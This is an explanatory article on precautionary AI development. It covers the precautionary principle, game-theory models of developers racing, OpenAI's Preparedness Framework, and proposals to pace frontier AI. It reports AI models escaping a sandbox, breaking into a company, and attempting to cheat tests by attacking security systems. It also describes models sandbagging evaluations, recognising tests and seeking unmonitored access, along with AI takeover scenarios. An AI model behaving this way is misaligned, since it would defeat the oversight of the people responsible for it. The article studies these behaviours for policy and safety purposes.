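# Precautionary AI development: giving up competitive advantage for collective safety

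## The precautionary idea and the basic games of competition

Precautionary AI development means slowing or pausing work on advanced AI systems while serious doubts about their safety remain, even if rivals gain ground. The choice falls mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. If one of these companies spends an extra six months testing a model before release while a competitor keeps building, it may lose customers and investors to that competitor. The opposite policy is racing, which means developing as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work.

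A precautionary norm is a shared rule that a developer must slow down, stop or prove its system is safe when nobody has ruled out a serious risk. Whether such a norm makes sense depends partly on how much caution an unproven danger justifies, which environmental lawyers and philosophers have long debated. It also depends on whether a developer can be cautious without losing too much ground to its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps answer that question.

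### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of harms that regulators caught too late. Asbestos is the usual example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* opens with it. People discounted the danger to the lungs because science had not yet proved the link, and the proof often came after the damage. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it by then.

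The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The principle does little beyond ruling out this excuse for inaction. It covers only such threats and cost-effective measures, and states have to apply it only as far as their capabilities allow.

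In January 1998, some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and went much further. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It sets no minimum severity for the harm and no limit on the cost of the measures. It also shifts the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and calls for an open process in which the people affected take part and not proceeding at all is an option.

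Under a Rio-style rule, an AI developer could not refuse an affordable safety measure just because the danger remains unproven. A Wingspread-style rule would require the developer to show that a new system is safe before going ahead, while its critics would have to show very little. Sunstein points out that the weight of this burden depends on what the developer has to prove. He borrows a four-step scale from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that includes intermediate rules. At the first step, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. At the second, regulators keep activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. At the third, they require the best available technology unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk. At the fourth, they prohibit the activity unless the proponent shows the same.

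### The objection that strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, accepts the weak version. People wear seat belts against accidents that will probably never happen, and sensible governments act before they are certain of harm. He would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence controls.

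Sunstein attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he reads as a demand to regulate whenever a possible risk to health, safety or the environment meets a low standard of scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this rule gives decision-makers no guidance. In the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against running such risks excludes them all. Sunstein considers this a deeper problem than the possibility that anyone who followed the rule would go broke, though he sees some merit in that complaint. Financial ruin is also a danger, so a consistent follower of the rule would have to take precautions against it too.

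In some of his examples, a precaution destroys a benefit that would have saved lives. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them, so it is hard to say which policy is "precautionary". In other examples, the precaution creates a substitute risk. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered cutting the arsenic limit in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of over $200 million a year, estimates of the lives saved ranged from five a year to over a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people off local water systems and onto private wells with more arsenic.

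Both problems apply to AI with little adjustment. Holding back a system that speeds up medical research also delays the resulting medicines. A careful developer's pause may shift the work to a competitor that tests less, which is a substitute risk in Sunstein's sense.

Sunstein gives a psychological explanation for why the strong version seems to offer guidance. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. When they consider only one risk, "be careful" seems to have an obvious meaning.

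The standard reply is that he criticizes a version of the principle that is easy to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Randall's 2011 argument that the paralysis depends on two unstated assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most formulations reserve precaution for severe dangers, and in historical cases of late regulation the two risks were typically far from equal. Randall accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. His argument seems enough to defeat the charge that precaution is incoherent. But it requires someone to compare the dangers of acting with the dangers of waiting, and precaution was supposed to help when nobody could measure those dangers well.

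### Precaution for catastrophes only

Sunstein himself later defended narrower principles. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued for precautions against worst cases when the possible outcomes are catastrophic. One reason he gave is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a low-probability catastrophe. Another is that officials may delay without good reason when the costs fall now and the benefits arrive in the distant future. He also relied on the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

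*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out a companion principle for harms that nobody can undo. Under this principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of such a harm should buy an "option", meaning that they give up something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A temporary pause in AI development fits this description fairly well, because the developer gives up some income and competitive position to keep a choice open while evidence comes in. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, removes that choice because nobody can recall the copies.

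The philosopher Stephen Gardiner arrived at a similar restriction from decision theory. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin performs poorly as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the favourable circumstances are 99% likely.

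Gardiner's 2006 "core" principle therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The probabilities of the outcomes are unknown or very insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The threats under consideration are realistic.

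Buying insurance meets the conditions, and Gardiner thinks climate policy does too. In his view, disputes about climate precautions are mostly over whether the conditions hold, for instance over which outcomes are unacceptable.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's rule captures what precaution is. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better, and that these practices can't be ranked by strength. The formal rules also conflict with each other. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the land animals that drink there. If the lake's death is scored at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin advises leaving the lake alone. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares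 each result with what the other choice would have produced, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smaller. That shortfall is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so minimax regret advises treatment. Hansson regards leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice, but other writers prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

Despite these disputes, writers increasingly advocate catastrophe-only versions, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. These versions are also the most promising basis for a norm in AI, since they do not require a developer to stop over every flaw. The second of Gardiner's conditions is probably the hardest to meet. Many people care a great deal about what advanced AI could add to medicine or income, so the claim that we can do without these gains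 is contested. The condition also assumes that caution guarantees an acceptable minimum, which a developer with competitors cannot guarantee alone.

### A worked example with two firms

In this invented example, two firms develop the same kind of AI system, and each decides whether to be careful or to race without seeing the other's decision. A firm's payoff is the amount it would earn on average from a given pair of choices. If both are careful, each earns 60. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 100, while the careful firm earns 20. If both race, neither gets ahead and each again earns 60.

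Racing also risks a disaster that wipes out both firms and leaves each with nothing. The probability of this disaster is p when one firm races and q when both do. Each payoff must therefore be multiplied by the probability that no disaster happens. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 20(1−p), 100(1−p) |
| **A races** | 100(1−p), 20(1−p) | 60(1−q), 60(1−q) |

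Without disasters, the two firms together earn 120 in every cell, so racing only moves money from one to the other. With disasters, racing also puts the whole 120 at risk. A careful firm facing a racer is especially badly off because it has lost most of its market and is still exposed to a disaster it did nothing to cause. Caution secures the kind of guaranteed minimum that Gardiner's rule needs, but only when both firms are careful.

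An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Finding one means working out what each firm would do if it knew the other's choice. Three pairs of values for p and q lead to three different results.

| Chance of disaster | Lone racer earns | Careful firm facing a racer earns | Each earns if both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, q = 0.4 | 80 | 16 | 36 | Prisoner's dilemma |
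| p = 0.5, q = 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 24 | Assurance game |
| p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Caution is always best |

In the first case, p = 0.2 and q = 0.4. If the other firm is careful, racing earns 80 and caution 60. If the other firm races, racing earns 36 and caution 16. Racing is better either way, so it is the dominant strategy. Both firms race and each expects 36, although each would have expected 60 if both had been careful. Neither firm has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains 20 by racing. An enforced penalty of more than 20 on racing would make caution the better choice whatever the other firm does.

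If the danger rises to p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, caution earns 60 against a careful rival and racing earns only 50, because a lone racer now has an even chance of destroying its own winnings. Against a racing rival, racing still earns more, 24 to 10. Each firm does best by matching the other, so this is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both firms are careful and one in which both race.

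In the assurance game, each firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to be careful. If a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to race, caution has an expected payoff of 35 (half of 60 plus half of 10) and racing has one of 37 (half of 50 plus half of 24), so the firm races. Caution has the higher expected payoff only when the firm puts the probability of its rival being careful above 7/12, or about 58%. Because neither firm wants to be the only one racing, a believable promise can be enough to keep both careful, even without a penalty for breaking it, but doubt alone can also start a race that both would rather avoid.

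With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, a race between both firms almost certainly ends in disaster. If its rival is careful, a firm earns 60 by being careful too and 50 by racing. If its rival races, it earns 10 by being careful and 6 by racing. Each firm would therefore hold back out of self-interest, without needing an agreement or trust. Racing alone still gives a firm a competitive advantage, because it earns 50 while its careful rival earns 10, but it would earn 60 by holding back.

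The market is the same in all three cases, so the size of the shared risk determines which game the firms are playing. In the payoff table, caution is the better reply to a careful rival when 60 exceeds 100(1−p), that is, when p is above 0.4. It is the better reply to a racing rival when 20(1−p) exceeds 60(1−q), that is, when q is above (2+p)/3, which is about 0.83 if p is 0.5.

In a fourth combination, it is fairly safe for one firm to race but not for both. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.8, a firm does better to race if its rival is careful (80 rather than 60) and to hold back if its rival races (16 rather than 12). Game theorists call this chicken. Each firm wants to be the one that races and tries to convince the other that it will not give way.

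The thresholds are uncomfortably high. In this example, a firm facing a careful rival prefers to race at any p below 40%, although every increase in p lowers the two firms' combined expected earnings. The payoffs also leave out harm to the public. If a disaster would cause such harm, society would want caution at a level of risk even further below the one at which the firms choose it unprompted. The 40% figure depends on the invented prize. If a lone racer earned 70 instead of 100, a firm facing a careful rival would stop racing at about 14%, while a prize above 100 would raise the threshold above 40%.

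The example also assumes that both firms know p and q and agree on them. Nobody has a settled estimate of either for frontier AI, so the older argument about precaution becomes relevant again. Firms act on the risk they believe in. Suppose firm A believes the low figures (p = 0.2, q = 0.4) and firm B believes the middle ones (p = 0.5, q = 0.6). A sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. B would be careful if A were, but it can see that A will race, and racing too gives B a payoff of 24 instead of 10. Both firms therefore race, even though B believes disaster is more likely than not.

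## What a precautionary norm requires of a developer

A rule telling developers to be careful about unproven dangers gives them little to act on. They need to know what counts as a warning, what to do when one appears, and when they may carry on as before. The warning, or trigger, is the measured capability, incident or level of risk at which the developer must act. The rule must also establish whether the company has to prove safety or its critics have to prove danger, and who decides.

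AI companies gave the first detailed answers to what a precautionary norm requires of them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of leading developers. It found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards prove insufficient, and that they typically schedule tests during training and both before and after release. OpenAI's policy deserves a closer look because one of the company's models reached the policy's highest danger level in 2026.

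### OpenAI's rule on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability if the danger is also plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Like the rules Sunstein and Gardiner came to favour, the framework applies only to catastrophes, and it includes something like Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic.

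Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it passes either of two tests:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
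- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The burden of proof falls on the people who want to proceed. At OpenAI, they compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and can decide without waiting for their recommendation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

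On paper, OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself as the proponent, as the Wingspread Statement called for. But OpenAI's own management decides whether the company has met that burden, and the test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has no numerical threshold.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Like a player in the assurance game, OpenAI is fully cautious only if others are cautious too, although the clause sets a minimum for its safeguards.

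### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. Work that met the controls could continue.

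Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did so partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

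OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

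The company then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for such a model. When tested with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions open only to a small group of testers. Customers bear some of the burden of this caution, since OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

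The trigger worked well. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether the threshold had been reached, 25 days before formally declaring that it had. Whether OpenAI took the required action is harder to assess, because the framework calls for a halt and OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new controls. Those controls arguably supplied the missing standard, which would allow compliant work to continue. But OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way on 18 August. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while it urgently wanted to meet it.

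The company also decided for itself when the restriction could end. It planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test Astra, but the framework gives such testers no power to block a release. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one forbidden request in twelve got past this layer of protection. Other layers may catch those requests, and the improvement over Sol is large, but the framework contains no figure that outsiders could use to judge whether the combined result is good enough.

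### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case lets others inspect a developer's reasoning about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied them to both developing and deploying AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

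A safety case must state the assumptions that connect a test result to a safety claim and give evidence for each. For example, Astra's clean record in the cheating tests supports the claim that the model will not attack its surroundings only if the tests resemble its real working conditions and the model did not realise it was being tested. If the safety case states both assumptions, a reviewer who rejects one can see which conclusions depend on it.

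On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict. Under the 2025 framework, a company could train a model until tests suggested a dangerous capability. Under the proposal, it would have to justify continuing even if no test had yet suggested one.

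Much of the guidance concerns training conditions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by the company or the public.

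The proposal would also change who judges safety cases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The managers' performance reviews would cover how they handled the safety case and any incident. A veto is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's right to advise, but all the reviewers would still work for the company, and a delay would hurt its business.

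OpenAI had put part of this into practice by 18 November, after an 11-day pause in training that followed another incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. OpenAI also credits its standards with holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It acknowledges that the reviews slow its releases, and its rivals don't have to accept the same delay.

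### Three rules that an auditor could check

A government could impose a norm on every developer at once. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published four options for doing so in the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposals followed an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for tools to pace AI development, meaning to advance capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. The group wrote its proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative.

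Three of the options restrict how companies use their computers and models. The simplest is a temporary pause. The government would require a company to devote all its computing power to inference for outside customers, so it could run existing models but not train new ones. An auditor would check this by measuring the share of computing power that serves those customers.

A company could prepare for the pause by generating training data in advance to use once the restriction ends. It could also keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. It would retain the income from its existing products but delay its next ones, and any capacity it could not sell would stand idle. Safety experiments that need large computers would also stop unless the government exempted them, and companies could then try to pass off capability research as safety work. The group therefore regards the pause as a stopgap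 until the government can introduce a rule that allows training to resume.

A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving its models. A company that had been using half of its capacity to develop new models would have to cut that share to a tenth of its previous level, although it could earn more from customers and would gain some useful knowledge from the safety research. The group's projection counts that knowledge as equivalent to another 5% of computing power for capability work.

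Companies could evade both minimums. A company could sell computing power to a friendly customer, have that customer generate training data, and buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on data from their customers. Whistleblowers might be enough to expose violations if the penalties were harsh, but the group would prefer embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's.

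The safety minimum has a deeper problem, which is that much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to tell which is which. The group would therefore require companies to publish the research they count toward the minimum. A company would have little reason to spend its safety share on improving its products if it had to pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors. But a company may not want to use its best code in experiments it must publish, and safety research on inferior code is less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some secrecy about things like model design, and raise the share if this produced real safety work.

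The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly in tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

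As an alternative to the minimum shares, the government could restrict which models do AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist such research. The auditor would check a model's age and whether its work counts as AI research. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so the rule would need to define "finished". Deciding what counts as research would probably cause more disputes than establishing a model's age. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could disguise capability research as exempt work.

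How much a company loses by following this rule depends on how much AI contributes to research. If a new model is only slightly more useful to researchers than one from nine months ago, the company loses little. If new models greatly speed up the development of their successors, the company loses a great deal, but this is also when the group considers rapid progress most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development might accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a model becomes able to sabotage the research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

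### A ceiling on risk

The group's fourth option would limit danger directly, rather than limiting computing power or model age, which matter only because they affect danger. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a ceiling.

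The group considers this the best option if a government can carry it out well. A company with a strong safety case could move quickly, while one that caught a model misbehaving would have to withdraw it or add protection. This would give companies a reason to use slower but safer designs and to monitor their models constantly. A fixed share of computing power is cruder and gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research.

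The measurement, however, is an expert opinion about an event that has never happened. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures. A government could use the ceiling to punish a firm it disliked, or take a bribe to spare another. A rule about computing power leaves less room for judgement. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund research that will produce results only years later.

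The group illustrates the ceiling with figures it calls highly uncertain. It starts from Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. At full speed, AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental work would follow 18 months later, and the chance of an AI takeover would be 75%. The group supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and concludes that three companies could each run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

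The post gives no calculation, and its note on the 1% figure discusses the difficulty of defining when a takeover has happened, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If each of the three companies has an independent 1% chance of causing a takeover in a given month, the probability that none does so is 0.99³, or about 97%. The cumulative risk over n months is 1 − 0.99³ⁿ, which reaches 40% after about 17 months. This fits the group's figures well. By the same method, a 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

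| Risk per company per month | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% | 9% |

The fit depends on the dangerous period lasting about as long as it would at full speed. But the rule is meant to slow companies down, and the group estimates elsewhere that the United States acting alone could gain at most about a year. If the period grew from 18 to 30 months, three companies at 1% would reach a cumulative risk of 60%. Staying at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.6%. The number of companies matters just as much. Six companies at 1% each would reach 40% in under nine months. To limit the total risk, a government would have to lower each company's ceiling whenever another one joined the frontier.

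Assuming the companies' failures are independent raises the figures. If all three companies used the same flawed method, their failures might coincide. With complete overlap, the combined risk would be 1% a month, or about 16% after 17 months.

The group admits that its ceiling is "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event could end in human extinction. The group defends the ceiling by arguing that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI systems are changing so fast. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces an unexpectedly capable model, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre, and assessors would have to believe that managers would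 follow those plans. The group based the ceiling on what it thinks the United States could manage without cooperation from other countries, and would tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

That reasoning is coherent if 75% is the realistic alternative. It compares the danger of acting with the danger of the available substitute, as Randall's defence of precaution requires. But a 40% chance of catastrophe falls far short of the acceptable minimum that Gardiner wanted a cautious choice to guarantee, and the case for tolerating it rests on estimates that even the group considers tentative. Someone who thought that an international agreement was possible, or that the full-speed risk was much lower, would have no reason to accept the same ceiling.

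### When the restriction should begin

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about starting immediately, with some expecting a clear benefit and others a small one or none. Waiting is risky because companies may already have passed a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees they have reached this one. All the members favour a moderate trial now, such as devoting a minimum of 5–20% of computing power to safety, so that officials and companies learn how to run a stricter system.

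In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a conditional restriction. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against their misuse. Companies below the thresholds would carry on as before.

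The institute doubts that the evidence justifies restrictions now. It accepts that companies are automating more of their research but finds little agreement on whether this has accelerated progress overall. In its reading, Anthropic's tests suggested that the company's recent Mythos models had started a faster trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even complete automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. A slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth, the kind of loss that Sunstein said strong precaution fails to account for.

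Despite these doubts, the institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to prepare guidelines that include risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and plans for moving resources without ruining the companies. It fears that a government caught unprepared by a serious incident would impose a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres. Near-term measures should target only serious and irreversible harm, be worthwhile even if the danger proves small, and avoid putting cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage.

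An if-then rule can appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Those who expect AI research to accelerate sharply get a way to slow it, and those who don't can agree because they expect the rule never to be triggered. But the compromise works only if the threshold is clear and the response is prompt. Under the institute's guidelines, crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, which leaves the hardest decision until the danger has arrived. The institute asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities kept growing exponentially.

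Choosing a measure for the threshold is also difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability level. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew.

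OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests, as the basis for these levels. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is attractive for a common rule because it is a single number that companies can follow as models improve. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a shared measure, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

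## Why competition wears caution down

In the two-firm example, each firm could only be careful or race. Real developers choose how careful to be, and they can cut a week of testing or a layer of monitoring without abandoning safety. Economists have modelled races between inventors since the late 1970s, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts. Several newer models extend that work to AI, where one competitor's haste can ruin every competitor. In these models, developers who fully understand the danger may still give up much of their safety.

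### How the winner's safety level sets the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner picked s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems are never used.

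A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

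- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety at s = μ/(en), where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither gains an advantage, because each wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen complete safety. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Each team cuts safety further because it will probably lose, and the danger of its own system matters only if it wins.

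If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up would have to lower its own to 0.2 to catch up. Winning with a safety level of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth the same (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most its lead divided by e, which means it has to be less cautious when its rival is close.

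With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that any knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance. Adding teams also raises the risk throughout the table, except when capability matters far more than precautions and teams know only their own capability. In that case, at μ = 10 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win against a larger field.

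### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look more closely at the number of companies. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

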